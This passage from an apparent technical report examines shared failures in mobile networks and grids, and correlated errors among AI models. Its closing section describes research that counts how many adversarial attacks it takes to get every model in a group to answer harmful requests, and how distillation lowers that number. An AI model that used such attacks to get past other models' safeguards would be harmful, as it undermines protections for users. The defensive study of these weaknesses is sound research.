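CrowdStrike already released its main sensor program in stages. Its own staff used each new version first, followed by early adopters, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. CrowdStrike did not release the small pattern files this way, but it has since added stages for them and lets customers decide when and where to install them.

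Releasing security files slowly gives attackers more time. Most changes to a radio network are less urgent, and an operator can usually wait a few weeks for a better energy-saving model, for example.

A short trial would probably not have caught the flaw in AT&T's switches. The flaw caused its first major failure after about a month on 114 switches, or roughly 114 switch-months of operation. One failure gives only a very rough estimate of the rate. If that estimate is about right, a month's trial on five switches would have had about a 4% chance of exposing the flaw, and a month's trial on half the switches about a 40% chance.

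AT&T might have benefited more from leaving some switches on the old software for much longer. The flaw could still have disrupted the updated switches, but the others would not have failed in the same way. An operator could do the same with AI by keeping an older model in some regions for several months after introducing a new one elsewhere.

A staged rollout would not have helped with Ericsson's certificate, because it expired on the same day however carefully an operator had installed the software. SoftBank had already been running the software for nine months. Ericsson might have found the problem by testing the software with the clock set forward.

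Staged rollouts work best for faults that appear quickly and are easy to notice. They would catch an AI model that crashes, but a model that makes bad decisions only during a national emergency could pass through every stage and reach the whole network.

Operators also need to stage the release of everything that can change a system's behaviour. CrowdStrike's AI models went through a staged release because they were part of the sensor program, while an ordinary data file went to everyone. A mobile operator could make a similar mistake by testing a new model carefully but sending a new threshold or policy to all its base stations at once.

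### Identical controllers acting at the same moment

The software cases all began with a mistake in a product, but equipment can also cause trouble together when each unit works as its designers intended. On an electricity grid, for example, every generator responds to the same frequency, which rises when generators produce too much power and falls when they produce too little.

#### The German 50.2 Hz rule

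European grids normally run at 50 Hz. Under German requirements introduced in 2005 and 2006, small generators on local networks had to switch off immediately if the frequency reached 50.2 Hz. Solar power played a negligible role at the time, according to Döring of the consulting firm Ecofys. By 2012, Germany had about 31 gigawatts of solar capacity, around 70% of it on local networks.

Switching off one rooftop system during a surplus helps the grid slightly, but switching them all off at once could, in the worst case, have removed about 14 GW from a European grid designed to cope with a sudden loss of 3 GW. If a surplus of 1 GW had pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz, the rule could have turned it into a shortage of 13 GW.

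The trigger was also realistic, since the frequency in Germany had reached 50.2 Hz during the Italian blackout of 2003 and again during a European grid failure in 2006. Germany had too little solar power on both occasions for the rule to matter much. Engineers recognised the danger before a similar event happened on a sunny day, so the hazard, though serious, never caused a blackout.

Having many manufacturers did not help, because the hazard was in the standard. Inverters convert a solar panel's output into the form the grid uses, and every inverter that followed the standard would switch off at the same frequency, regardless of its manufacturer or the quality of its software. The third position, which combines common interfaces with different products, would not have prevented this.

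The repair was slow even though engineers understood the problem. FNN's *Study on the 50.2Hz Problem* (2011), from a German technical body for electricity networks, estimated that about 315,000 systems needed new settings. Döring puts the number at about 400,000. Technicians would have to visit most of the sites, because often only systems much larger than 100 kilowatts could be changed remotely. FNN expected the work to take about three years and cost between €65 million and €175 million, excluding some management costs.

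A German ordinance of July 2012 set a deadline of the end of 2014 for retrofitting solar (PV) installations. pv magazine's *Germany retrofits 200000 PV installations to meet 50 Hz requirement* (2014) reported that the work was delayed because it involved network operators, system owners, installers and inverter manufacturers. Electricity customers paid for it through network charges and a levy. The installations' common rule made the problem easy to describe, but fixing it still required hundreds of thousands of site visits.

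FNN's solutions are useful for AI because they kept a common standard but stopped all the equipment from switching off at once. Some inverters would reduce output gradually as the frequency rose, while others would still switch off, but at different frequencies. If engineers had spread the switch-off points of all 14 GW evenly between 50.2 and 51.5 Hz, each rise of 0.1 Hz would have removed about 1.1 GW, well within the 3 GW limit.

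Clean Energy Wire's *Solar power poses no risk to German grid stability* reports that such behaviour has been mandatory for solar inverters across Europe since 2018, and that gradual reductions have already helped steady the grid in some cases. Other countries had needed similar changes. Italy also started a large programme to upgrade existing equipment, according to *Dispersed Generation Impact on Continental Europe Region Security* (2014) from ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

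Mobile operators could use the same method. Suppose 10,000 base stations lose contact with a failed controller and all wake their sleeping cells at once. If each station draws an extra kilowatt, the total is only 10 megawatts (MW), which would have little effect on a national grid. But many phones might try to change cells at the same time and overload the software that manages their connections. A standard could prevent this by giving each base station a different delay.

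#### The Blue Cut fire

On 16 August 2016, a wildfire in southern California caused a series of faults on high-voltage power lines. One fault lasted only about 42 milliseconds, but solar plants across a wide area lost 1,178 MW of output. They lost it because of how their inverters responded to the fault, which had not cut off power to any of the plants.

NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017) sets out what happened. (NERC is the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid.) It found three causes:

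- **A false frequency reading.** About 700 MW was lost because inverters detected a frequency below 57 Hz and switched off. The real frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. The line fault had briefly distorted the electrical signal, and the inverters acted after 10 milliseconds, less than one full cycle of the grid's current.
- **A pause during low voltage.** About 450 MW came from inverters that were set to stop supplying power when the voltage fell too far. They took about two minutes to return to full output.
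- **Another protective shutdown.** About 100 MW came from inverters that shut themselves down to protect against high current. The manufacturers had not yet found out why.

When manufacturers replayed the recorded signal through their inverters, one model gave the false frequency reading and other models handled the signal correctly, so using different models gave some protection. It gave less protection against the low-voltage pause, which was the normal setting on most installed inverters. NERC's *Inverter-Based Resource Disturbance Analysis* (2018) lists 26 solar developments and ten inverter manufacturers in the data investigators collected.

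As with the German rule, a standard was part of the problem, but this time because its wording was ambiguous. NERC's standard required generators to stay connected within a range of frequencies and allowed them to switch off outside it to protect themselves. But it used the words "instantaneous trip", which many manufacturers took to mean that their inverters had to switch off at once.

Certification made the confusion worse. The US electrical code required these plants to use certified inverters, but the certification tests came from a standard for small generators on local networks. Parts of that standard contradicted NERC's, so equipment could pass the required tests and still behave badly on the main grid. TM Forum and others now plan to certify AI systems for telecoms, and certification could spread a fault there in the same way if the tests favour the wrong behaviour.

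The wider grid withstood the loss, and its frequency recovered in about seven minutes. The manufacturer of the faulty model agreed to make its inverters wait five seconds before switching off for low frequency. That is 500 times as long as before, which is long enough for a brief distortion to pass.

Other changes were harder. One manufacturer said about 40% of its installed inverters would have to be replaced or heavily modified to keep supplying power during low voltage. Some inverters came from companies that no longer existed. The grid operators found 11 similar losses between August 2016 and May 2017, and NERC's *April and May 2018 Fault-Induced Solar PV Resource Disturbances Report* (2019) covers two more.

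The false reading is a warning for AI in the radio network, where some control loops are also too fast for a person to intervene. If a blueprint has every base station act on a single measurement, one brief distortion could trigger them all. A short delay, or a second measurement of a different kind, would make this less likely. Either would also slow the system's response to a real emergency, so engineers have to choose the delay carefully.

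### When shared behaviour changes the conditions

Solar inverters follow simple rules, whereas AI agents can interpret information and choose what to do. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether AI agents could still act together in a harmful way. The study put agents built on language models into simulated financial markets. Each agent's trades changed the price, and all the agents saw the new price before trading again.

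#### How similarly the models traded

The researchers first gave seven models the same 64 trading situations, running each situation five times per model and averaging the results. They removed the part of each model's trading that responded to the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left.

Pairs of models with higher scores on general tests of ability were more alike in this remaining behaviour. Coming from the same company made no clear difference. The 21 pairs overlap heavily because they come from only seven models, so the statistical result is less certain than it looks. The remaining behaviour was not necessarily wrong, since two models might respond in the same sensible way to a price trend.

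The study uses a formula to show why the similarity matters. If *N* agents each have remaining behaviour with variance *σ*² (a measure of how widely it varies), and the average correlation between them is *ρ*, the variance of their average is:

(1 − *ρ*)*σ*² / *N* + *ρσ*²

The first part shrinks as more agents join, because their differences cancel out. The second part stays the same however many there are. Ross and colleagues measured a variance of 0.021 for a single model and a floor of 0.010 for a very large group. Putting those figures into the formula gives:

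| Number of agents | Variance if they were independent | Variance with the measured similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.0002 | 0.010 |

Going from one agent to four removes about three-quarters of the variance if the agents are independent, but only about 40% at the measured similarity. Going from four to 100 then removes much less. Redundancy is limited in the same way as in the example of four mobile operators, except that the agents' actions vary in size, while the operators' systems either work or fail.

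#### What happened in the markets

The researchers then ran markets of 100 rounds with one asset. Its true value rose from 100 to 120 about a third of the way through and fell to 90 about two-thirds through. Some traders bought and sold at random. The others were copies of one language model, and the researchers varied the copies' share of the market.

With accurate information, increasing the share of AI agents kept the market price closer to the true value for all three models tested. When every trader was an AI agent, the average error was about 1.3 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The agents' similar behaviour helped here because they all pushed the price in the right direction.

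False information reversed the result. In every round, the researchers gave all the agents the same eight comments, which claimed that the estimate of the asset's true value was 25–30% too high. With only AI agents in the market, the average error was five to seven times that of a market with only random traders. Every trade moved the price towards the true value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments, the share of trades that did so fell to 68% for Gemini, 54% for Haiku and 42% for Sonnet, the model that scored highest on general ability.

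These results warrant caution because the researchers ran each condition with false comments only three times, and the markets were much simpler than real ones. The comments also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured how readily they followed instructions. Each market contained only one language model, so the study doesn't show whether a mixture would have done better. Ross and colleagues say it is an open question whether the same thing happens outside finance.

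The study is most relevant to telecoms where several agents act on the same part of a network. Suppose a faulty sensor reports that one cell is almost empty. If ten agents all send phones there, the cell becomes overloaded. The agents will correct the mistake if they can see the real load, but they will keep sending more phones if they continue to trust the sensor. Rival operators usually run separate networks, so this kind of feedback is less likely to spread between them unless they share masts or let customers roam between networks.

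### An outage without a shared product

A single operator's mistake can also cause a large outage, so a list of only shared faults can make them look like the main cause. On 8 July 2022, the Canadian operator Rogers lost its mobile and fixed-line services because of its own error. BIV's *CRTC posts independent report on Rogers outage, says company made necessary changes* reports that the outage lasted more than 24 hours and affected more than 12 million customers.

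According to the *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability*, published by Canada's telecom regulator (CRTC, 2024), Rogers was in the sixth phase of a network upgrade when its staff removed a filter from the routers that pass traffic to the core of the network. Routing information then flooded the core routers, and they crashed.

Rogers used the same core network for its mobile and fixed-line services, so customers who had bought both from Rogers as a precaution would have lost both. This was a different kind of shared design, since no supplier had sent out a faulty update and no standard required the change. Buying different AI models from different companies would not have prevented the outage.

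The review of the Rogers outage found that an overload limit on the core routers could have prevented the failure. A reference architecture could require this well-defined safeguard, and an auditor could check for it. The outage is therefore better evidence for sharing safety practices than for avoiding common designs.

The repair was slow partly because the company's operations centre and other important sites had no backup connection from another provider. Engineers could not reach some equipment remotely and had to travel to it. A blueprint could require an emergency connection, but that connection would have to come from a network that does not depend on the same core.

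The Rogers outage also shows why it is hard to estimate the share of outages with a common cause from well-known cases. AT&T, Ericsson and CrowdStrike alone would suggest that shared software causes nearly every major failure. Rogers weakens that conclusion, but four selected cases still can't provide a percentage. To estimate one, a regulator would need to classify every outage over several years, including small ones, and record which products and settings the failed systems had in common.

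### Has a shared AI model caused an outage yet?

Investigators did not trace any of these outages to a shared AI model. This does not rule out such a failure elsewhere, especially since most of the outages did not involve AI. The CrowdStrike outage comes closest because the company's sensor contains AI models, but CrowdStrike says the faulty file was separate from them.

The past cases are a better guide to some AI faults than to others. A bad update, an expired certificate or a missing overload limit could disable an AI system in much the same way as any other software. However, a model that gives a plausible but wrong answer may not crash, so engineers might take much longer to notice the error than CrowdStrike took to withdraw its faulty file.

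The cause of an AI model's failure could also be harder to prove. AT&T's engineers found the suspicious code by examining the faulty program, and then reproduced the problem in a laboratory. To reproduce an AI model's failure, an operator would need the exact version of the model and the data it received at the time. Without those records, an outage caused by a model that sent too many phones to one cell could be counted as ordinary congestion.

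## Do different models and vendors fail independently?

A second AI model protects a network only when the first is wrong and the second is right. Testing each model's accuracy separately cannot show how often that happens.

Researchers have measured how often separately built systems fail together, first with programs written by people and more recently with AI models. They have repeatedly found more joint failures than they would expect if the systems failed independently. Using different systems usually still helps, but much less than multiplying their failure rates would imply.

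### Twenty-seven programs for one task

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming. Separate teams write programs for the same task, and a computer runs them all and uses the majority answer. If the teams make independent mistakes, two of three programs will rarely be wrong at once.

The best-known test of this assumption is Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment. Their later paper, *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, describes how students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor missile. After a 200-case entry test, the researchers ran the programs on a million random inputs.

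Six of the programs never failed, and the average program failed on 700 inputs per million. When three programs voted, the average failure rate fell to about 40 per million.

If three programs fail independently, each with a small probability *p*, the probability that at least two fail is about 3*p*². For *p* = 0.0007, that is 1.5 failures per million. This estimate is approximate because it treats all the programs as equally reliable. It suggests that voting cut failures by a factor of about 17 but still left about 27 times as many as there would have been if the programs had failed independently.

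The method's main supporters, at the University of California, Los Angeles, objected that the students had worked too casually and that a stricter process would have removed most of the shared faults. Knight and Leveson replied that nobody had shown this in a controlled experiment. A group led by David Eckhardt of NASA analysed 20 programs from four universities, written with a process closer to the one the critics preferred, and also rejected the hypothesis that the programs failed independently.

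More testing may not solve the problem either. In a study of eight programs, Leveson and her colleagues found that extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made programs fail together. A likely reason is that testers overlook the same things as programmers.

Another objection, more useful for mobile networks, was that a vote should count as wrong only if the failed programs gave similar wrong answers. Knight and Leveson counted every case in which a majority failed, because a system that can't produce an answer has failed too. But a base station that received three different commands could at least notice the disagreement and fall back on fixed rules. It loses this protection when there are only two possible answers, such as leaving a cell on or switching it off, because two wrong programs then always agree.

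### Some situations are hard for everyone

The faults in the 27 programs often looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the code. An engineer who found no common bug in two products could therefore still miss that both fail on the same input.

In 1985, Eckhardt and Lee argued that teams that never communicate will still tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are hard for everyone.

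Suppose 2% of network situations are hard. Each program fails in half of the hard situations and none of the easy ones, so it fails 1% of the time. The programs fail independently of one another in hard situations. But across all situations, two programs fail together 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5% of the time, which is 50 times the 0.01% expected if their failures were independent overall. Four programs fail together 0.125% of the time, compared with 0.000001% under overall independence.

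Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, gives the general formula for an AI that writes software and another that checks it. It works for any two systems:

P(both fail) = E[*a*] × E[*b*] + Cov(*a*, *b*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two systems' chances of failing in a given situation, and E is the average over all situations. The first term is the chance that both fail if their failures are independent, which is 0.01% in the example. The covariance adds the other 0.49%. It is positive when both systems tend to be more likely to fail in the same situations.

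The covariance can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed in 1989 that teams forced to use different methods could in principle produce systems that fail together less often than independent ones would. For example, if one method failed only when crowds left a stadium and another failed only in storms, the two would almost never fail together. An operator choosing a backup should therefore look for one whose weak points differ from the main system's, even if it is less accurate on ordinary days.

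### The same experiment with AI agents

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the missile experiment with programs written by AI. Its 69 attempts combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight attempts produced programs that passed a 200-case entry test, and 27 of those programs then ran on a million inputs without failing.

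The remaining programs often failed together. At least two failed on 429 of the inputs; if failures had been independent, about 115 would have been expected. Voting still reduced the average failure rate from 387.44 per million for one program to 130.99 for three. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 11,844 had no observed failures.

| Experiment | Programs | Failures per million, one program | Failures per million, voting trio | Voting trio if failures were independent |
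|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | 27 | 700 | 40 | 1.5 |
| NASA | 20 | 6,000 | 200 | 108 |
| Ron and colleagues | 48 | 387 | 131 | 0.45 |

The last column applies the 3*p*² formula to the average failure rates and is not a result from the experiments. By this calculation, the trios of AI-written programs failed nearly 300 times as often as they would have if their failures had been independent. They still failed only a third as often as single programs.

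The average combines trios that never failed with trios that did. The 5,452 trios that failed averaged about 416 failures each, and none had more than 419, so nearly all of them probably failed on the same 419 or so inputs. Voting corrected this shared mistake when only one program in the trio made it, but not when two did.

A single bad program also accounts for much of the threefold gain. It produced 10,469 failures, more than half of the experiment's total. The other 47 programs averaged about 173 failures per million, not far above the 131 for voting trios. A longer entry test would have been a cheaper fix. A program that fails this often has about a 12% chance of passing 200 random cases, but almost no chance of passing 1,000.

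#### A shortcut that many models took

The most common mistake was in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, which the program must do for two of the 15 conditions. When the points form a long, thin triangle, the smallest circle containing them has the longest side as its diameter. Many AI agents instead calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which can be much larger, so they could wrongly conclude that the points didn't fit.

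Ron and colleagues trace most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. This seems too strong for the circle mistake, because the specification was clear and the agents used the wrong method. The only real ambiguity they identify is in two other conditions, where programs could measure an angle in two ways that give different answers in very close cases.

A standards body can fix an ambiguity with clearer wording, but that may not stop many models from taking the same wrong shortcut. Clearer wording also can't help if the rule is already clear but harmful, as with the German 50.2 Hz rule for solar inverters.

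Using different coding tools didn't reliably prevent joint failures. Among pairs in which both programs failed at least once, 87 of 158 pairs from different tools failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 34 of 52 pairs from the same tool. The experiment used one specification and one program per combination, so another run would probably give somewhat different numbers.

### How much twelve models gain by voting

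Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) used a wider range of tasks in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. They gave 224 programming contest problems to twelve models, which wrote solutions in five languages from three styles of instruction. The researchers discarded programs that failed basic tests and had groups of the remaining programs vote.

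They then compared the improvement from voting with the improvement it would have produced if the failures had been independent. A score of 1 means voting achieved all of that improvement, and 0 means it achieved none.

| Programs in the vote | Share of possible gain, one model | Share of possible gain, different models |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| Five | 0.24 | 0.44 |

Across all combinations, the scores were 0.43 for three programs and 0.44 for five. On average, a single program solved 88% of the problems completely, and five voting programs solved 91%. If the programs had failed independently, five voting together would have solved roughly 95%.

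Using different models helped much more than running one model several times. Different programming languages helped a little, and different instructions made almost no difference. This supports Gradient Institute's advice to use AI reviewers with different training.

The choice of models mattered too. The pair whose failures overlapped least, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, achieved 69% of the possible gain with five programs. One pair of weak models did worse with five programs than a single program did on average.

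No combination beat the best single model, GPT-OSS, which solved 98% of the problems. The best pair solved 97%. An operator that wants the highest average accuracy in its own network should therefore test the best single model before paying for several. But if all four operators in a country chose that model, their remaining failures would tend to coincide.

The models' failures also overlapped more on difficult inputs. In ordinary tests, an average of 66% of program pairs failed together significantly more often than chance would predict. The average rose to 72% in tests at the limits of a problem, such as the largest permitted input. A second model may therefore help least in unusual conditions, when operators are most likely to need a backup.

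Failures that look different can also have the same cause. For one problem, 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but Nogueira and colleagues traced most of these to the same mistaken idea. The programs used overall totals, such as the dimensions of a grid, instead of checking how its parts were connected.

Nogueira and colleagues consider contest problems the best case for independence because the problems are precise and self-contained. They argue that models that fail together on such tasks are unlikely to fail independently on messier ones. This is plausible, but vague requests might instead lead different models to make more varied mistakes. The study also left out the largest frontier models.

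### Different companies, same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong, using more than 350 models. In one set of 349 models, the wrong answers matched 42.3% of the time, compared with 12.7% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 71 models, they matched 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

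Models can easily agree on wrong answers more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong answers seem plausible to almost anyone. These shared errors are still a problem for operators, since they can lead separate systems to take the same harmful action.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only modestly more often than models from different companies. The difference was about 7 percentage points in the larger set and about 2 points in the smaller one. In the larger set, models with the same design agreed on wrong answers about 8 points more often. Most of the agreement therefore had causes other than a shared company or design.

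In an extreme case, a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated link between them. Buying both would give a customer almost no protection against wrong answers to questions like these.

The study also tested what happens when one model grades another. The grader scored weaker models too high because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger between models from the same company.

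In a simulated job market, 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to pick a quarter of the applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with the 0.3% expected if each firm had chosen independently at random. This comparison overstates the shared error, because all the firms were hiring for the same job and some applicants were presumably unsuitable for it.

#### Do better models fail more alike?

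Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models were more likely to give the same wrong answers, even after allowing for company and model design. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinct failures than weaker ones.

The two results don't necessarily conflict. Kim and colleagues counted identical wrong answers to multiple-choice questions, while Nogueira and colleagues counted failures on the same software tests. Better models might make fewer common mistakes but agree more often on those that remain. For now, operators can't assume that progress in AI will make their systems either more or less alike.

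#### What a change of vendor leaves in place

Two vendors may build on the same foundation model, and they may also have used distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems may share, and using a different vendor removes few of them.

| What two systems may share | Does a different vendor remove it? |
|---|---|
| Training data | Usually not, because vendors use much of the same public material |
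| Model ancestry | Partly |
| Training and safety procedures | Yes |
| Surrounding tools and instructions | Not by itself |
| Method of checking, such as a learned model or fixed rules | Not by itself |
| Specification or goal behind each check | Not by itself |

Ghanem also proposes a test for a model that reviews another model's work. Engineers compare how often the reviewer misses the other model's mistakes with how often it misses mistakes they planted independently. The ratio of these rates would be 1 if the two models failed independently. A reviewer that misses 30% of the harmful changes proposed by an AI but 10% of the planted ones has a ratio of 3.

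### When every model is wrong

The all-wrong rate is the fraction of inputs on which every model in a group gives a wrong answer. Comparing the models two at a time can't show how often this happens.

The table below shows two groups of three models in four equally likely situations. The numbers come from a proof in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026).

| Situation | Wrong models in the first group | Wrong models in the second group |
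|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and B | A |
| 3 | A and C | B |
| 4 | B and C | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong half the time and each pair is wrong together a quarter of the time. Two models that failed independently would have the same rates, so a regulator that tested the models in pairs would find nothing unusual in either group. But the three models are never all wrong at once in the first group and are all wrong 25% of the time in the second. If all three failed independently, the rate would be 12.5%.

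Which group is safer depends on how operators use the models. If each model runs a separate network, the first group is safer because at least one network always works. If the three models vote inside one network, the second group is safer because its majority is wrong in only one situation, compared with three for the first group.

#### Measurements on up to 67 models

Chen measured how often every model tested got the same question wrong (the all-wrong rate), using several kinds of questions and models from up to 21 providers. The intervals show how uncertain each rate is.

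| Type of question | Models | Questions all models got wrong | All-wrong rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
| Harder mathematics | 67 | 13 of 298 | 4.4% | 2.3–7.3% |
| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to about 3% |
| Science, written answer | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |

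For the first set of mathematics questions, Chen also used the overlap between every pair of models to predict how often all 67 would fail on the same question. The prediction was 2.3%, less than half the measured 5.2%, probably because there are a few questions that every model gets wrong, which pairwise figures can't fully capture. Adding more models can't reduce the rate of shared failure below the share of such questions, just as adding operators wouldn't remove a common cause of failure among the four mobile operators.

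The all-wrong rate also limits what an operator can gain by choosing among models' answers, because no vote or selection program can find a right answer when every model is wrong. On the first set of mathematics questions, the best model made 54 mistakes, and at least one other model was right in 37 of those cases.

However, finding that right answer is difficult. In a separate test with 15 models, Chen trained a program to choose the best model for each question. It achieved about 9% of the possible gain, and the result was too uncertain to rule out no gain. Network operators may do better where they can try a command on a simulated network before using it.

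#### Why multiple choice looks safer

Lucky guesses could explain the zero for multiple-choice science questions, so it may be less reassuring than it seems. If 52 models each guessed at random among four options, the chance that all of them would get the same question wrong is about one in three million.

Chen tested this by asking some of the same questions again without the answer options. All 18 models in this test got the same 10 of 79 questions wrong, as graded by a panel of AI models. That count rises to 19 if every judge must approve an answer for it to be marked correct, and falls to 3 if one judge's approval is enough.

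Other researchers have found multiple-choice questions that every model they tested got wrong. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026), all four models were wrong on six of 46 science questions. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models were wrong on 160 of more than 12,000 questions, most with ten options, and sometimes they all gave the same wrong answer. The share was higher in the 2026 test, which may be partly because a smaller group has fewer chances of a lucky guess.

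Some network decisions, such as whether to turn a cell on or off, resemble multiple-choice questions. Diagnosing a fault or writing a new configuration is more like answering an open question. If the pattern in these tests carries over to networks, operators using different models should worry more about shared failures in open-ended tasks.

Chen's results are useful but need confirmation. Chen is the only author, and the main mathematics result depends on 17 questions. A wrong answer key would also make it look as if every model had failed a question. Chen reduced this risk in the programming test by keeping only problems with a known solution that passed.

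### Can training remove shared errors?

Developers could try to make models fail differently on purpose. Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold (2026), in *Monoculture Robust Learning*, studied how well this can work when all the models learn from one dataset. (This is the Jon Kleinberg who co-wrote the 2021 paper on hiring.)

A model may be wrong because of random choices during training, such as its starting values. Training several models with different random choices can then help, and Cohen and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the chance that all of them are wrong falls exponentially with the number of models. But if the dataset contains no example of a rare situation, every model trained on it may fail in that situation.

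If a dangerous traffic pattern appears in one of every 1,000 records, a dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Developers would need about 4,600 records to reduce this chance to 1%, and about 6,900 to reduce it to 0.1%. Cohen and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no training method can avoid this need for more data.

The same numbers support sharing data. If four operators each collect 1,000 separate records, each has a 37% chance of missing the pattern, and there is a 1.8% chance that all four miss it. If they pool their records, the chance that the shared dataset has no example is also 1.8%. Pooling therefore lowers each operator's chance of a gap from 37% to 1.8% without changing the chance that all four have one.

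This calculation assumes that one correct example is enough to learn from, but a wrong label in the shared data could mislead every operator. Bommasani and colleagues found that training on shared records can also make the models' failures overlap more. As a compromise, operators could share records of rare and dangerous events but keep their everyday training data separate.

### What a network test would need

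These experiments used programs, mathematics, science questions and job applications, but no measurements from a telecom network or an electricity grid. Many models in the radio network are much smaller than language models and learn from radio measurements rather than public text. Their failures might overlap less if each operator trained its models on data from its own network, or more if several suppliers used the same simulator.

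The percentages therefore can't be applied directly to mobile networks. Eckhardt and Lee's explanation is more general, because it requires only that some situations are harder than others. This is surely true of radio networks, so the safest starting assumption is that different models will fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

Operators could measure the overlap themselves:

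1. They would collect past and simulated situations, including rare ones, and agree on which actions would be harmful in each.
2. Each operator would run its own model on every situation.
3. An independent group would count how often one, several or all of the models chose a harmful action.

The testers would need 3,000 independent cases without a joint failure to show that the all-wrong rate was below 0.1%, and 30,000 to show that it was below 0.01%. This follows from the same rule that requires 300 months without an outage to show a monthly risk below 1%.

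The mix of test cases matters as much as the number. Thousands of quiet weekdays would give a low all-wrong rate without testing whether the models could handle a storm. The testers should therefore report results for ordinary and extreme conditions separately. They should also repeat the test whenever an operator changes its model. Operators could submit only their models' answers, so they wouldn't have to give rivals access to the models.

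## How many systems can one attack or one compromised component reach?

The tests of shared wrong answers measured how often models fail together by accident. An attacker deliberately looks for such failures, so a shared weakness too rare to matter in normal operation can still be dangerous.

Suppose four mobile operators use the same AI application to switch off quiet cells, and one traffic pattern in ten million makes it switch off busy cells instead. If the application makes 1,000 of these decisions a day in each network, each operator would encounter the pattern about once every 27 years. An attacker with a copy of the application could search for the pattern on a computer, then try to reproduce it in all four networks on the same evening.

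Giving four networks separate designs makes it harder for an attacker to bring down all of them but, as with accidental outages, makes it more likely that at least one fails. Suppose each design has an independent 10% chance of containing a weakness that the attacker can find. The chance that all four networks have such a weakness is then 0.01%, and the chance that at least one does is 34%. If the networks share one design, both chances are 10%.

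The attacker also has to reach each operator's system. With a shared model, that usually means getting false measurements or instructions into four separate networks. A compromised software component reaches those systems more easily because the operators install it themselves.

### Counting the attacks an attacker needs

Security researchers usually test one model at a time, or test whether an attack on one model also works on another. Neither test gives the number of attacks needed to defeat a whole group. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, propose a measure that does. Systemic adversarial robustness is the smallest number of distinct attacks that together defeat a chosen share of a group of models, divided by the number of models in the group:

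systemic adversarial robustness = *k* / *M*

Here *k* is the number of attacks and *M* the number of models. A low score means that a few attacks are enough. With four systems, the score could work out like this:

| Weaknesses of the four systems | Attacks to defeat all four | Score | Attacks to defeat three | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attack defeats them all | 1 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.25 |
| One attack defeats three, and the last needs its own | 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 |
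| Each needs its own attack | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0.75 |

An attacker can defeat every system in all three rows, so testing one system at a time would give identical results for each row. The rows differ in how much work the attacker must do. If each attack takes three months to prepare, the attacker needs three months in the top row and a year in the bottom row, where the first attack could also warn the other three operators.

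The score's lowest possible value depends on the size of the group, so 0.25 is the minimum for four systems but not for eight. A group that no set of attacks can defeat scores 1, the same as a group in which each system needs its own attack. Because the score measures only how widely weaknesses are shared, an operator still needs ordinary tests to find out how weak each system is.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues first tried the measure on three groups of 20 small programs that recognise handwritten digits. The programs in the first group differed only in their random starting values. Those in the second also differed in training data and methods, and those in the third had different model designs as well. The third group required the largest number of distinct attacks, and this remained true when the researchers allowed stronger attacks. This gives some support to the third position, because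 variety among programs doing the same task made the attacker's job harder.

### Weaknesses inherited through distillation

Models from different companies may have less of this variety than they appear to, because developers often train newer models, called students, on the outputs of a few leading models, called teachers. This practice is called distillation.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained two groups of language models on outputs from the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, and then on outputs from Anthropic's Claude Opus. One group had eight models from five developers. The other was less varied, with five Qwen models and one Llama model. At each stage, the researchers estimated how many attacks it took to get every model in the group to answer a harmful request.

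| Stage | Mean attacks to defeat all eight varied models | Mean attacks to defeat all six less varied models |
|---|---|---|
| Before distillation | 5.408 | 3.258 |
| After the first teacher | 4.072 | 3.072 |
| After the second teacher | 3.824 | 1.728 |

Even before distillation, the attacker needed fewer attacks than there were models. Sharing a teacher cut the number of attacks needed by 29% for the group of eight models and by 47% for the group of six. Most of the reduction came from the first teacher in the group of eight and from the second in the group of six, so neither teacher consistently had the larger effect. Defeating half of the eight models took about 2.0 attacks before distillation and 1.4 after.

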